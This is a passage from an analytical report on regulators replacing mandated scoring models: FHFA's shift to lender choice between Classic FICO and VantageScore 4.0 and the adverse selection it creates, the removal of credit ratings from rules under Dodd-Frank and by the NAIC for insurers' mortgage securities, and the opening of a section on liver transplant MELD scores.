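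FICO treats the advice as a judgment about accuracy and says that FICO 10T "won the competition". VantageScore calls this a misrepresentation. The documents don't show which is right, because FHFA blacked out nearly all of the analysis. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may have found VantageScore less accurate, or they may have wanted to avoid running two scores. The FHFA Office of Inspector General, which saw the full record, noted concerns about the complexity of using several models. It also found that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had not told FHFA whether each model passed their assessment of the business consequences. The Act requires FHFA to ensure safe and sound operation, but the Inspector General found that FHFA's staff never recorded a conclusion that the approved models were consistent with it.

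VantageScore became a second supplier because FHFA overruled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that would have to use its score. If FHFA had followed their advice, a newer FICO score would have replaced the old one, and FICO would have remained the only supplier.

### Ten years of scores for old loans

Mortgage insurers need to know how past loans with a new credit score performed before they can set premiums for it. Collecting that record from new loans would take years, but analysts can avoid the wait by calculating the new score for old loans. They can then match each score to the loan's payment record, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already publish, and count how many borrowers with a score of 700 stopped paying. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative* (2026) confirms that the timetable for both new models depended partly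 on publishing such data.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of loans in July 2024. The earliest loans date from April 2013, because trended data were not reliably available from all three credit bureaus before then, and the latest date from March 2023. The data cover the pandemic but not the 2008 crisis, when a score's ability to predict default mattered most. Two months before the release, five trade groups had warned FHFA in *Release of Historical Credit Score Data* (Mortgage Bankers Association, 2024) that their members expected the information to be insufficient.

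The matching scores for FICO 10T came out two years later, in July 2026. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac say that each release needed a contract, data collection and testing, and that they and FICO agreed on terms only in December 2025. The scores came out seven months after that, so the wait for a contract probably accounts for most of the two-year gap.

The gap mattered because FHFA's original plan required both scores. VantageScore could not enter until FICO 10T was ready, and FICO 10T could not be ready until FICO had signed. The plan therefore made VantageScore's entry depend on the cooperation of FICO, the incumbent, which lost nothing by waiting because lenders kept buying Classic FICO. This does not show that FICO stalled, and the company says it wants FICO 10T in use as soon as possible.

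### From both scores to lender choice

FHFA had aimed to start requiring both FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 in the last quarter of 2025. In January 2025 it withdrew that date after industry complaints and did not set another. On July 8, 2025, under a new director, Bill Pulte, it dropped the requirement for both scores and announced that lenders could use either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0, without waiting for FICO 10T.

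FHFA could change course this easily because the requirement was still a condition for buying loans. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, even the 2022 approval of the two models was an order, not a rule, so FHFA did not have to submit it to Congress for review.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began a limited rollout of VantageScore 4.0 in April 2026 with 21 approved lenders, according to MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update*. By September there were 50. On September 4, Pulte ordered the two companies to accept the score from every lender (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). They formally did so on September 9.

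According to Fannie Mae's *VantageScore® 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026), a lender must use the same model for all borrowers on a loan and must request the VantageScore from all three bureaus. Manually underwritten loans still require Classic FICO.

### A borrower with scores of 642 and 708

An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, said in September that his company had seen many borrowers with scores such as 642 on Classic FICO and 708 on VantageScore. Suppose one of them buys a home with a $300,000 loan that covers between 75 and 80 percent of its value. The upfront fee depends on which score the lender submits and when. The first two rows below come from Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026), dated September 9.

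| Score the lender submits | Fee schedule | Fee rate | Fee on $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic FICO, 642 | Classic FICO | 2.25% | $6,750 |
| VantageScore, 708 | Separate VantageScore schedule, until September 30 | 1.75% | $5,250 |
| VantageScore, 708 | Shared schedule, from October 1 | 1.375% | $4,125 |

The separate schedule was the Classic FICO schedule shifted by 20 points, so a borrower with a VantageScore of 708 paid the same fee as one with a Classic FICO score of 688. Since October 1, both scores have used one schedule without the 20-point deduction (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*). The last row assumes that the shared schedule kept the existing Classic FICO fees, as Pulte had announced. If so, the change raised this borrower's saving from $1,500 to $2,625.

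The borrower's debts, income and chance of default are the same in every row. The $2,625 difference was an overcharge under Classic FICO if VantageScore is accurate for this borrower, but if Classic FICO is accurate, Fannie Mae now collects that much less for the same risk. One case cannot show which score is accurate, but the historical data can show how often borrowers with such a pair of scores defaulted. The lender has little reason to investigate, because it sells the loan and Fannie Mae guarantees the payments.

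In November 2025 Fannie Mae dropped the minimum score of 620 for loans that go through its underwriting software, so using the higher score does little to get a risky loan approved and mainly affects the loan's price.

### Adverse selection

Adverse selection occurs when one side of a deal knows more than the other and uses that knowledge to pass on the worse risks. Here the lender can see both scores and submit the one that gets the lower fee. This happens even if neither model is biased. Suppose four borrowers are equally risky, and a perfect model would score each at 680. Each real model scores two of them 20 points too high and the other two 20 points too low, and the two models' errors are unrelated.

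| Borrower | Classic FICO | VantageScore | Score the lender submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| B | 700 | 660 | 700 |
| C | 660 | 700 | 700 |
| D | 660 | 660 | 660 |

With either model alone, two of the four borrowers score 700 and the average is 680. When the lender can choose the model, three score 700 and the average is 690. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then collect less in fees, even though the borrowers are no safer. Borrowers who score lower on VantageScore do not offset this, because their lenders can stay with Classic FICO. One loan originator with a long credit history told Mortgage Professional America that people like her tend to score lower on VantageScore.

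Real models use the same credit files, so their errors overlap and the effect is smaller than in this example. *"Lender choice" introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting* (2025), by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, estimates the effect from more than 45 million mortgages made between 2013 and 2023. Under lender choice, default rates within a score band are about 30 percent higher on average. If 1 percent of the borrowers in a band used to default, 1.3 percent would do so now. Each band loses some of its better borrowers to the band above and gains weaker ones from the band below, so the same score now indicates a higher risk. This does not mean that defaults rise by 30 percent overall.

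The loss falls first on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which are still in government conservatorship. Mortgage insurers share it on loans above 80 percent of the home's value, and investors share it through securities that carry part of the two companies' default risk. Clifford Rossi, a risk consultant whose study the National Taxpayers Union quotes, expects consumers to eventually face higher costs, but says nobody can predict how much adverse selection will occur. If Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac raised all their fees to recover the money, borrowers whose two scores agree would subsidise those whose scores differ. Milliman's *Assessing the impact of "lender choice" on loan-level price adjustments* (2025) calculated the fee changes that would keep total revenue the same.

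FHFA knew about this risk. In 2017 it considered making each lender keep to one score for a fixed period, and in 2022 it required both scores so that lenders could not exploit a choice between them. The current policy has neither protection. FHFA promises to add safeguards "as appropriate", but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have removed the 20-point deduction, which had offset part of the effect, whether or not it was meant to.

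Accepting some adverse selection was arguably reasonable, because letting lenders choose a score brought in a competitor sooner. Requiring two scores on every loan would have been safer, but lenders would have had to buy both, and neither new score could have come into use until FICO 10T was ready. The savings that lenders advertise are a weaker argument for lender choice. Rocket Mortgage says that borrowers who saved money with VantageScore saved an average of $1,600 at closing. To the extent that these savings come from lower upfront fees, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collect that much less, and society gains only if those borrowers are priced more accurately under the new score.

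### How quickly lenders moved

VantageScore 4.0 accounted for more than 20 percent of the mortgages that went into securities in October 2026, up from 5 percent in September, according to company figures reported in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). The value of loans delivered with the score rose from $3.5 billion to $9.56 billion, and its market share rose faster still because total mortgage volume fell by 29 percent. If total volume had stayed at September's level, October's VantageScore loans would have made up about 14 percent of it.

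The starting point is also uncertain. During the limited rollout, from May to August, the score's reported share was above 9 percent with only 50 lenders participating. A fall to 5 percent in the month when every lender gained access would be odd, so the two figures may rest on different counts. Measured from 9 percent, the share roughly doubled. The fee change may also explain the low starting figure. The shared schedule applied to loans sold from October 1, so a lender with VantageScore loans ready in late September could get lower fees by holding them for a few days. Such delays would have lowered September's share and raised October's.

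Fannie Mae reported that 37 percent of the conventional applications created in its underwriting software in September included a VantageScore. But an application can include a score the lender never uses to price the loan. Equifax had announced free VantageScores a year earlier, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Responds To Credit Scoring Market Disruption* (2025), and Pennymac, a large buyer of other lenders' loans, requires both scores on the VantageScore loans it buys. The 20 percent is therefore the better measure of use, since the 37 percent shows how widely lenders were looking at the score.

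### Whether the mandate or the network effect had been holding lenders back

Until April 2026, the mandate prevented lenders from using a VantageScore to sell loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. VantageScore's rise since then suggests that little else was preventing its use by then. Under a strong network effect, investors would have paid less for loans with an unfamiliar score, insurers would have charged more, and hardly any lender would have gone first. Instead, 50 lenders used VantageScore for months despite the 20-point deduction, while nearly everyone else stayed with Classic FICO. Investors in mortgage securities were also calm. Hollier (2026), in *VantageScore Impact on MBS Market Likely Minimal*, identified the upfront fees as the biggest likely complication for them.

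FICO's shareholders seem to have valued the mandate. Its shares fell about 20 percent in early trading on the day of Pulte's September order. Some of that drop may reflect his announcement the same day that FHFA was seriously considering letting lenders use two credit reports instead of three, which would reduce the number of scores they buy.

But the network effect may have been weak in 2026 only because regulators and companies had spent four years reducing it. They had published the historical scores. In August, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac added VantageScore tables to their financial requirements for mortgage insurers (Hollier, 2026, *GSEs Update PMIERs for Use of VantageScore 4.0*). From October 26, Fannie Mae changed its disclosures to investors who share its credit risk (Fannie Mae, 2026). If FHFA had permitted VantageScore in 2022 without this preparation, insurers would have had no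 data for setting premiums, and few lenders could have used the score.

Because lenders could choose a score for each loan, they could also switch gradually. A lender could try VantageScore on one loan and keep Classic FICO for the rest, so its whole business never depended on other firms switching too.

The terms of acceptance also mattered. Before VantageScore loans had a fee schedule, credit report resellers told HousingWire that the lack of one was one reason for slow adoption. In May 2026, *Questions Remain on VantageScore 4.0 Implementation* (Hollier, 2026) predicted that lenders and investors would stay cautious until Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were more open about the fees. The general opening and the shared fee schedule then came three weeks apart, so the October figures cannot distinguish lenders who had been waiting for permission from those who wanted a lower fee.

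Many lenders have not switched. Melissa Cohn of William Raveis Mortgage, who has worked in the industry for 44 years, said her company would stay with FICO and not adopt VantageScore "until we're forced to use it" (Once, 2026, *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules*). She considers FICO the more conservative model. Nearly four-fifths of October's loans still used Classic FICO, although lenders were not required to use it.

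### Which score predicts default best

A common test of a credit score ranks borrowers from riskiest to safest and counts how many of the later defaults fall in the riskiest tenth. Companies often report the difference between two models as a relative gain. If one model's riskiest tenth contains 40 of every 100 defaults, a 13 percent gain means the other's contains about 45.

Most of the published comparisons come from companies with a stake in the result. VantageScore (2025) tested its model against Classic FICO on ten years of mortgages and extended the comparison in *Head-to-Head Comparison*. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, disputed these results in its own study, which National Mortgage Professional covers in *'Great Credit Score War' Heats Up* (2025). FICO paid for Glowacki and Huff's (2026) Milliman study, *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage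 fit statistics*, and has published its own interpretation of the historical scores released in July 2026.

| Study | Who paid | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore, July 2025 | VantageScore | Ten years of past mortgages | VantageScore 4.0 caught 11.2% more defaults than Classic FICO |
| VantageScore, later comparison | VantageScore | Mortgages of all ownership types | Up to 13% more defaults caught than by Classic FICO |
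| AEI, 2025 | AEI | Full sample, with no cut-off by score | Classic FICO slightly ahead on two of three measures |
| Glowacki and Huff | FICO | Six snapshots of credit bureau data | FICO 10T ahead of VantageScore 4.0 on all three measures |
| FICO, 2026 | FICO | Historical scores from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | FICO 10T could raise approvals by up to 5%, or cut delinquencies by up to 17%, compared with Classic FICO |

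AEI's dispute with VantageScore is largely about which loans to include when comparing the scores. In an opinion article in National Mortgage News, AEI's researchers objected that the most dramatic findings in VantageScore's favour came from loans with FICO scores of 720 or less. This cut-off puts Classic FICO at a disadvantage because it removes the borrowers Classic FICO rated safest, many of them correctly, and leaves it to distinguish among borrowers with similar FICO scores. Their VantageScores still vary widely, which gives VantageScore more chance to appear predictive. In *VantageScore 4.0's predictive power stands up to scrutiny*, also in National Mortgage News, VantageScore replied that the critique rested on misunderstandings.

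FICO makes a similar complaint about the low end of the scale. The historical data include few borrowers with scores below 620, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not normally buy their loans. FICO is right that this lowers Classic FICO's measured strength, but the size of the effect, 15 percent or more, is its own estimate. The data also provide little information about people whom Classic FICO had scored too low, as was true of FHFA's 2017 tests. The FICO-funded study partly avoids the problem by using credit bureau data on all kinds of mortgages, including ones that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not buy, but it too covers only people who got a mortgage.

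The difference between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 therefore looks small, and which performs better depends on the sample. AEI has no score to sell, though it argued publicly that a two-score system was premature. Its researchers also cite a study by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, that found a difference of one percentage point in cumulative defaults among the riskiest tenth. VantageScore's *Missing the Mark* (2024) rejected that study as "quantitatively flawed". The evidence favours FICO 10T over VantageScore 4.0, but it comes mainly from a study FICO paid for and from advice whose reasoning is still secret. Since July 2026 anyone has been able to compare the two new models on the same loans, which should produce better evidence.

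If the gain in accuracy is this small, it can hardly justify a four-year transition by itself. Price competition is a stronger reason. Equifax offered VantageScore 4.0 for $4.50 through 2027, less than half of FICO's price, and Experian later cut its VantageScore price to about a third of FICO's. Lenders could not use these offers for loans they sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac while those companies accepted only Classic FICO.

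### The timetable for FICO 10T

On November 24, 2026, FHFA published a schedule for FICO 10T, the other model it had approved in 2022. A few lenders are due to deliver the first loans using the score in December 2027, with a limited rollout in April 2028 and access for all lenders in September 2028. FHFA describes these dates as targets (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). Before the full rollout, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have to update their underwriting software, delivery systems, fees and insurer requirements, much as they did for VantageScore. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for the government, will accept both new scores from January 1, 2027, so the model itself is ready for use.

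FHFA intends lenders to eventually choose between the two newer models, so adverse selection will outlast Classic FICO. It could get worse while all three scores are in use. If a third model with unrelated errors were added to the two in the example above, seven of every eight borrowers who deserved 680 would have at least one score of 700. Milliman (2026) has extended its research to this three-score market.

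New credit scoring models are years old by the time mortgage lenders can use them. VantageScore 4.0 was nine years old when it became available to every lender, and FICO 10T will be about eight. VantageScore 5.0 appeared in 2026, while lenders were still adopting 4.0. It would have to go through the full review under the 2019 rule before lenders could use it for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. For version 4.0, that review lasted from February 2020 to October 2022, and the first lenders could not use the model until three and a half years later.

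## Credit ratings in financial regulation and what happened when insurers' regulators replaced them

A credit rating is a letter grade that gives an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. It is roughly equivalent to a person's credit score, but for companies, governments and individual bonds. On the most common scale, grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC to D, which means default. Investors call bonds graded BBB or better "investment grade" and the rest "high-yield" or "junk". Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, issue most ratings, and since the 1970s borrowers have usually paid for their own ratings.

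US regulators have relied on credit ratings since at least 1936, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, banned banks from holding bonds rated below investment grade, according to Carrier Management (2013). But ratings became a fixture of financial regulation only in 1975, according to the Office of Financial Research, a US Treasury agency. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote them into its net capital rule, which requires stockbroking firms to hold enough liquid assets to pay their customers. Firms must count each bond at a discount in case its price falls, and the SEC allowed a smaller discount on bonds that at least two agencies had rated investment grade. To stop firms from using just anyone's ratings, it accepted only those from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". Other regulators then used this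 category in their own rules.

### What a single downgrade sets off

Suppose a manufacturer has sold $100 million of bonds, and the rating agencies downgrade them from BBB to BB. If a life insurer owns the bonds, its capital charge rises from $1.3 million to $4.6 million (from 1.3 to 4.6 percent of their value). Regulators can intervene when an insurer's equity falls below twice its total requirement, so the downgrade ties up about $6.6 million more of the insurer's own money, before an adjustment for diversification. Under the rules that applied until 2013, a bank could no longer buy the bonds. If a pension fund has told its manager to hold only investment-grade debt, the manager has to sell them.

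The manufacturer's contracts may also refer to the rating. Some loans become more expensive after a downgrade, and some trading agreements require the downgraded company to hand over collateral. In September 2008 the three large agencies downgraded the insurer AIG, and its contracts then required it to hand over billions of dollars in collateral that it did not have.

Recognition also kept new agencies out. For three decades the SEC's staff granted it by letter, without formal criteria, and the main test was whether investors across the country already used the agency's ratings. Newcomers could hardly pass this test, because investors had little use for ratings that regulators ignored. After a series of mergers, only three recognised agencies were left by the start of the 2000s. Congress created a formal registration procedure in 2006, but the largest agencies' share of all ratings fell only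 from 98.8 percent at the end of 2007 to 96.5 percent at the end of 2012 (both figures from Carrier Management). The legal barrier was lower by then, but investors still wanted ratings they could compare with the ones they already had.

### Information or regulatory relief

Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argued in the 1990s that agencies were selling regulatory licences as well as information. If equity costs the insurer in the example above 10 percent a year, a BBB grade saves it about $660,000 a year compared with a BB grade. The insurer will accept a lower interest rate on the bonds in return, so the manufacturer gains from buying the better grade even if everybody knows that the bonds deserve a BB. The Office of Financial Research likewise says that agencies could expand their business by inflating ratings, because buyers preferred highly rated securities that carried low capital charges.

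The clearest evidence that a rating's legal status matters apart from the information it contains comes from 2003, when the SEC recognised a Canadian agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service. Investors could already read Dominion's ratings, so only their regulatory use changed. The economists Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found that companies' borrowing costs moved towards the levels implied by Dominion's ratings after the recognition. If Dominion rated a company one notch higher than other agencies did, the company paid about 0.39 percentage points less on its debt.

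This shows that buyers pay for the licence, but not that agencies inflated grades to sell more ratings. Critics who say they did point to mortgage-backed securities. S&P downgraded more than 30 percent of structured securities, the wider group that includes them, in 2008, 50 percent in 2009 and more than 30 percent in 2010, according to *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020). Honest mistakes about house prices could explain many of these downgrades. Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds had the same legal force and held up far better, so legal force alone can't explain what went wrong. It probably did the most damage where the product was new and a few banks brought the agencies a large share of their business.

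The rating agencies have long said that ratings are opinions about credit risk and that they did not design the rules that use those ratings. At a public hearing in 2009, their representatives told state insurance regulators not to rely on ratings for regulatory purposes. Suppliers of an endorsed model seldom ask a regulator to stop endorsing it, but by then the endorsement had brought the agencies blame as well as customers.

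### Section 939A and the slow removal from federal rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, gave every federal agency one year to find each of its rules that relied on credit ratings. The agency then had to replace those references with whatever standard of creditworthiness it considered appropriate. Within a month of the law's passage, bank regulators were considering a return to a much simpler way of setting capital requirements for mortgage securities, as Inside Mortgage Finance reported in *Agencies Begin Looking for Alternatives to Credit Ratings* (2010).

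The review had a deadline, but the replacement rules did not, and the last SEC rule in the table below took thirteen years.

| Rule | What replaced the rating | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds that national banks may buy | The bank's own finding that the issuer can meet its commitments | 2012 |
| Bank capital for securitised loans | A formula based on the quality of the loans and on who bears losses first | 2013 |
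| Stockbrokers' net capital | The firm's own finding that credit risk is minimal | 2013 |
| Money market funds | A finding of minimal credit risk by the fund's board or its delegate | 2015 |
| Limits on trading during a bond sale | A probability of default calculated with a statistical model | 2023 |

Several of these replacements hand the judgment to the regulated firm. This removes the dependence on three rating agencies, but examiners now have to check each firm's reasoning instead of looking up a grade. It also means that a firm that wants a bond to qualify judges whether it does. Banks may still consult ratings in their analysis, and many do. Part of the delay is understandable because ratings were cheap, public and comparable, and no alternative was all three.

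Regulators elsewhere ran into the same difficulty. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, proposed in December 2014 to drop ratings from its standard method. It later prepared to allow them again, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Basel Likely to Allow for Use of Credit Ratings to Gauge Risk*. Its chairman, Stefan Ingves, acknowledged to the industry that "not many of you liked the proposals."

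### Why investors went on using ratings

Section 939A applies only to federal rules, so it did not change the instructions that pension funds give their managers, the criteria for bond indexes or the terms of private loans. Changing a rating clause in an existing contract usually requires both sides to agree, and one side normally benefits from keeping it. New contracts could use another measure of credit quality, but a fund that invented its own would find it harder to compare managers or explain a loss to its members. The network effect, which was weak for mortgage scores in 2026, is much stronger for bond ratings because a bond may pass through many owners, and each needs to know how the next will classify it.

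The market is therefore still concentrated. Egan-Jones, a small recognised agency, cites an SEC count of 2.11 million ratings, of which S&P had issued 50 percent and Moody's 31.7 percent. This count may overstate how much competition there is. An opinion article in Open Banker objects that the SEC counts ratings instead of borrowers, so an agency that rates every bond of a single company counts as much as one that rates the same number of bonds from many companies.

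Removing ratings from federal rules thus reduced their legal force but did not much reduce their use. It also provides little evidence about whether a different model would have worked better, because federal agencies changed many rules at different times and replaced ratings with different things. The change made by US insurance regulators is a clearer test.

### How the insurance regulators replaced ratings

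States, not the federal government, regulate US insurers, so section 939A did not bind insurance regulators. State regulators work through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which has no formal authority but in practice designs the capital rules. Since 1994 these rules have sorted bonds into six risk categories, each with its own capital charge. Until 2009 a bond's credit rating alone decided its category.

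The wave of downgrades threatened to multiply insurers' capital requirements just as they were losing money. On November 3, 2009, the committee in charge circulated a proposal to replace ratings for about 18,000 residential mortgage securities. Its memo cited doubts about the ratings and said the existing process did not account for how much money a failing security would lose. The new method applied to insurers' accounts for the end of 2009. Twenty firms bid to supply the loss estimates, and the NAIC chose PIMCO, a large bond investor. A year later it hired BlackRock, another large investor, to do the same for securities backed by commercial mortgages.

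Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, describe the method. For each security, PIMCO or BlackRock estimates the loss of principal in five scenarios for the economy and property prices. The middle scenario has a probability of 50 percent, the two on either side of it 22.5 percent each, and the two extremes 2.5 percent each. The expected loss is the probability-weighted average of these losses, discounted to the present. A security with an expected loss of 30 percent has an "intrinsic value" of 70 cents per dollar of principal.

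The NAIC also changed how it used the estimate. A bad grade used to mean a high charge, but the charge is now roughly the gap between the security's value on the insurer's books and its intrinsic value. If the intrinsic value is about 70 cents, an insurer that carries the security at 75 cents needs about 5 cents of capital, and one that has already written it down to 70 needs almost none. The NAIC wanted to avoid "double jeopardy", in which an insurer takes a loss on a security and then has to hold capital against the same loss.

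This is a fair concern, but the new formula leaves out unexpected losses, which capital is supposed to cover. Becker and Opp show this with two invented securities. Each promises to repay $100, and an insurer has bought each for $50. The economy is equally likely to do well or badly.

| | Risky security | Safe security |
|---|---|---|
| Pays if the economy does well | $100 | $50 |
| Pays if the economy does badly | $0 | $50 |
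| Capital under the ratings rule (30% of $50) | $15 | $15 |
| Capital under the new rule (0.4% of $50) | $0.20 | $0.20 |

Both securities have an expected loss of $50, which the purchase price already reflects, so both get the lowest charge for a life insurer. That charge is right for the safe security, which cannot lose more than the price reflects, but the owner of the risky one could lose the whole investment while holding only 20 cents of capital against it. The old rule also treated the two alike, and its charge was far too high for the safe one. The new formula would do little harm across a large portfolio of unrelated risks, because losses above and below expectations would roughly cancel out. But mortgage securities tend to fail together, when property prices fall.

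### What happened to capital and to insurers' purchases

If the NAIC had kept ratings, capital requirements for residential mortgage securities, as a share of book value, would have risen by 426 percent in 2009. Under the new rule they rose by 41 percent. By 2012, insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for residential and commercial mortgage securities, 81 percent less than the $19.36 billion that ratings would have required. Becker and colleagues, with more data, estimated that the new rule had reduced capital requirements by over $18 billion by 2010.

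The change makes a good natural experiment because the NAIC stopped using ratings for mortgage securities but kept using them for corporate and municipal bonds. If insurers had simply become more willing to take risks after the crisis, their purchases should have become riskier in every asset class.

Insurers shifted to riskier securities only where the rule had changed. In the two years before the new rule for commercial mortgage securities, 92.5 percent of insurers' purchases of new ones were investment grade by value. In the two years after, the share was 47 percent. For corporate bonds, it barely changed, from 91.3 to 89.1 percent. Some of the drop in mortgage securities could reflect what was on sale, since the market was recovering from almost nothing. But Becker and Opp also measured how much of each new issue insurers bought. They found that insurers' share of risky mortgage securities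 rose by 5.6 percentage points relative to other high-yield securities, as insurers took the place of other buyers.

New purchases were still a small part of the total, because few mortgage securities came to market in those years. The reform had a larger effect on what insurers kept. Becker and colleagues found that high-yield securities made up an average of 2.6 percent of insurers' mortgage securities from 2005 to 2008, 22 percent in 2009 after the downgrades, and 34 percent in 2015. In the rest of insurers' bond portfolios, the high-yield share stayed at about 5 percent because they sold downgraded bonds and bought better ones. After the reform, a downgrade no longer raised the charge on a mortgage security, so insurers had less reason to sell it.

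The NAIC kept its six categories, so the charge jumps at five cut-off points. Securities just on either side of a cut-off carry almost the same risk but different charges. At most of the cut-offs, life insurers were more likely to sell the security just above than the one just below, which is hard to explain except by the difference in charge. Property and casualty insurers hardly reacted.

In *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, Hanley and Nikolova (2021) independently reached similar results. They also found a benefit: after the reform, insurers were less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities, sell corporate bonds merely to book a gain, or raise outside money. But the new rule also let insurers buy more low-rated mortgage securities while holding much less capital against them, and they found that the insurers that could save the most capital were more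 likely to do so. In the published version of the longer study, Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) add that financially constrained insurers were especially likely to keep downgraded securities. This is especially bad for policyholders, because these insurers were the least able to absorb a loss.

Large life insurers gained the most. Two companies, MetLife and the Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association, together saved $3 billion in required capital. Among insurers with more than $100 million in assets, those that benefited in 2010 had average assets of $10 billion, compared with $1.7 billion for the others. This difference partly reflects which insurers already owned mortgage securities, and it doesn't prove that the big companies arranged the change.

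### A better model or a more lenient one

The NAIC had presented the reform as a replacement for flawed ratings. Becker and Opp found that the new estimates predicted defaults no better than ratings, though they contained some information that neither ratings nor market prices did. Had they predicted defaults better, that might have explained the lower capital requirements. The agencies had already downgraded the securities by then, so the comparison is with corrected ratings, not the ones that had failed before the crisis. PIMCO and BlackRock also tended to value securities above their market price. Becker and Opp looked for signs that the two firms had favoured securities they owned and found none.

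Most of the relief therefore came from the formula rather than the estimates. More than 10 percent of the residential mortgage securities that the new rule placed in the lowest-charge category defaulted within three years, compared with less than 1 percent of those the ratings rule would have placed there.

Part of the $15.6 billion reduction was probably justified. The old charges took no account of write-downs, so $19.36 billion was probably too much for securities that insurers had already marked down heavily. The market for them also recovered strongly, and a rule that forced insurers to sell when prices were lowest would have turned paper losses into real ones. Nobody has worked out what the correct figure would have been. These arguments support relief for old securities during a crisis, but the NAIC made the change permanent and applied it to new purchases, which no insurer was at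 risk of being forced to sell. Consumer groups criticised the plan, as GlobalCapital reported in *Consumer Groups Criticize Insurers’ MBS Capital Proposal*.

It is unclear why regulators made the change. The industry may have pressed for it, or regulators may have feared a string of failures that they had no other way to prevent, since the NAIC could not exempt companies one at a time. Becker and Opp suggest another possible explanation, which is that when the industry is the main reviewer of a draft rule, it will point out only the mistakes that hurt it.

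Whatever the motive, the NAIC replaced ratings in a few months, while FHFA took years to replace mortgage scores and federal agencies took up to thirteen years to replace ratings under section 939A. Institutional inertia was weak because insurers wanted the switch and delay would have cost them billions. Speed is therefore poor evidence that a regulator has fixed an outdated model, since a model can also be replaced because the alternative is less demanding for its users.

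A regulator can guard against this by changing the model separately from the total capital it requires. It could first set the charges so that the total stays the same on the day of the switch and only its division among securities changes. If it also wants to lower the total, it can do so openly, with a stated reason and an expiry date. The NAIC made both changes in one step, and outsiders had to reconstruct the size of the cut afterwards.

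### The dispute over private ratings

Regulators still rely on ratings for insurers' other bonds, but the debate there is now about who issues the ratings. According to *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook* (Rosanes, 2026), nearly half of all life insurers' bonds are now privately placed, meaning the borrower sold them directly to a few investors. Many carry a private rating, which the agency shows only to the borrower and its investors. The rating still sets the capital charge, but other investors cannot compare it with their own view of the borrower.

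In 2021 the NAIC replaced its six charges for bonds with a finer schedule meant to track risk more closely. Insurers whose existing bonds fared worst under it then bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. These bonds pay more than public bonds with the same grade. The extra yield may partly compensate investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell, but it would also be expected if the grades were too generous. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, warned that ratings of private loans might be systematically inflated.

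The criticism reached Congress in 2026, and in September the NAIC defended its supervision of insurers' private credit in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Claims Journal, 2026, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*). It has also introduced new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance, aimed at some $1.2 trillion of private credit (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*). Other proposals would tighten the treatment of private ratings and raise the charge on some loans secured by shares from 6.8 to 30 percent, according to an analysis by the rating agency Fitch (Insurance Business, *Global capital revamp puts complex assets and FundedRe in regulators' sights*). Life insurers are resisting at least one of the changes, a new capital rule for asset-backed securities (St. Clair, 2026, *NAIC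 proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*).

The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a research centre, doubts that insurers' private debt is a problem. It found that insurers with more private debt were no weaker financially than their peers, and that adding private debt did not raise their estimated risk of insolvency. It wants regulators to act on evidence and not treat private credit as a threat in itself. The finding deserves weight, but it covers only the sample period, and the mortgage securities of 2006 also looked safe until property prices fell.

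A private rating can be generous because of which agency was chosen, even if the NAIC never changes its formula. A borrower that can pick among several recognised agencies is in much the same position as a mortgage lender that can submit the higher of two credit scores. AI developers would be too if they could choose among licensed verifiers. The loss estimates for mortgage securities do not have this weakness, because the NAIC chooses the supplier and pays for the work.

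## Transplant waiting-list scores that were revised by rule

The NAIC's new formula lowered capital requirements for insurers as a group. A formula for a transplant waiting list can't help all patients at once, because it adds no organs and moves each patient up only by putting them ahead of someone else. US rule-makers made a liver formula mandatory in 2002 and have still replaced it twice since. In 2022 they banned the race-based kidney estimates that had made many Black patients wait longer for a place in the queue.

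The liver formula, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), turns a few blood tests into a score from 6 to 40 that predicts a patient's risk of dying on the waiting list within 90 days. Patients with high scores generally get the first offers of a donor liver, although blood type and distance from the donor hospital also count. A small group of patients in immediate danger goes ahead of everyone with a score. A hospital that thinks a score understates a patient's need can ask a national review board for an exception.

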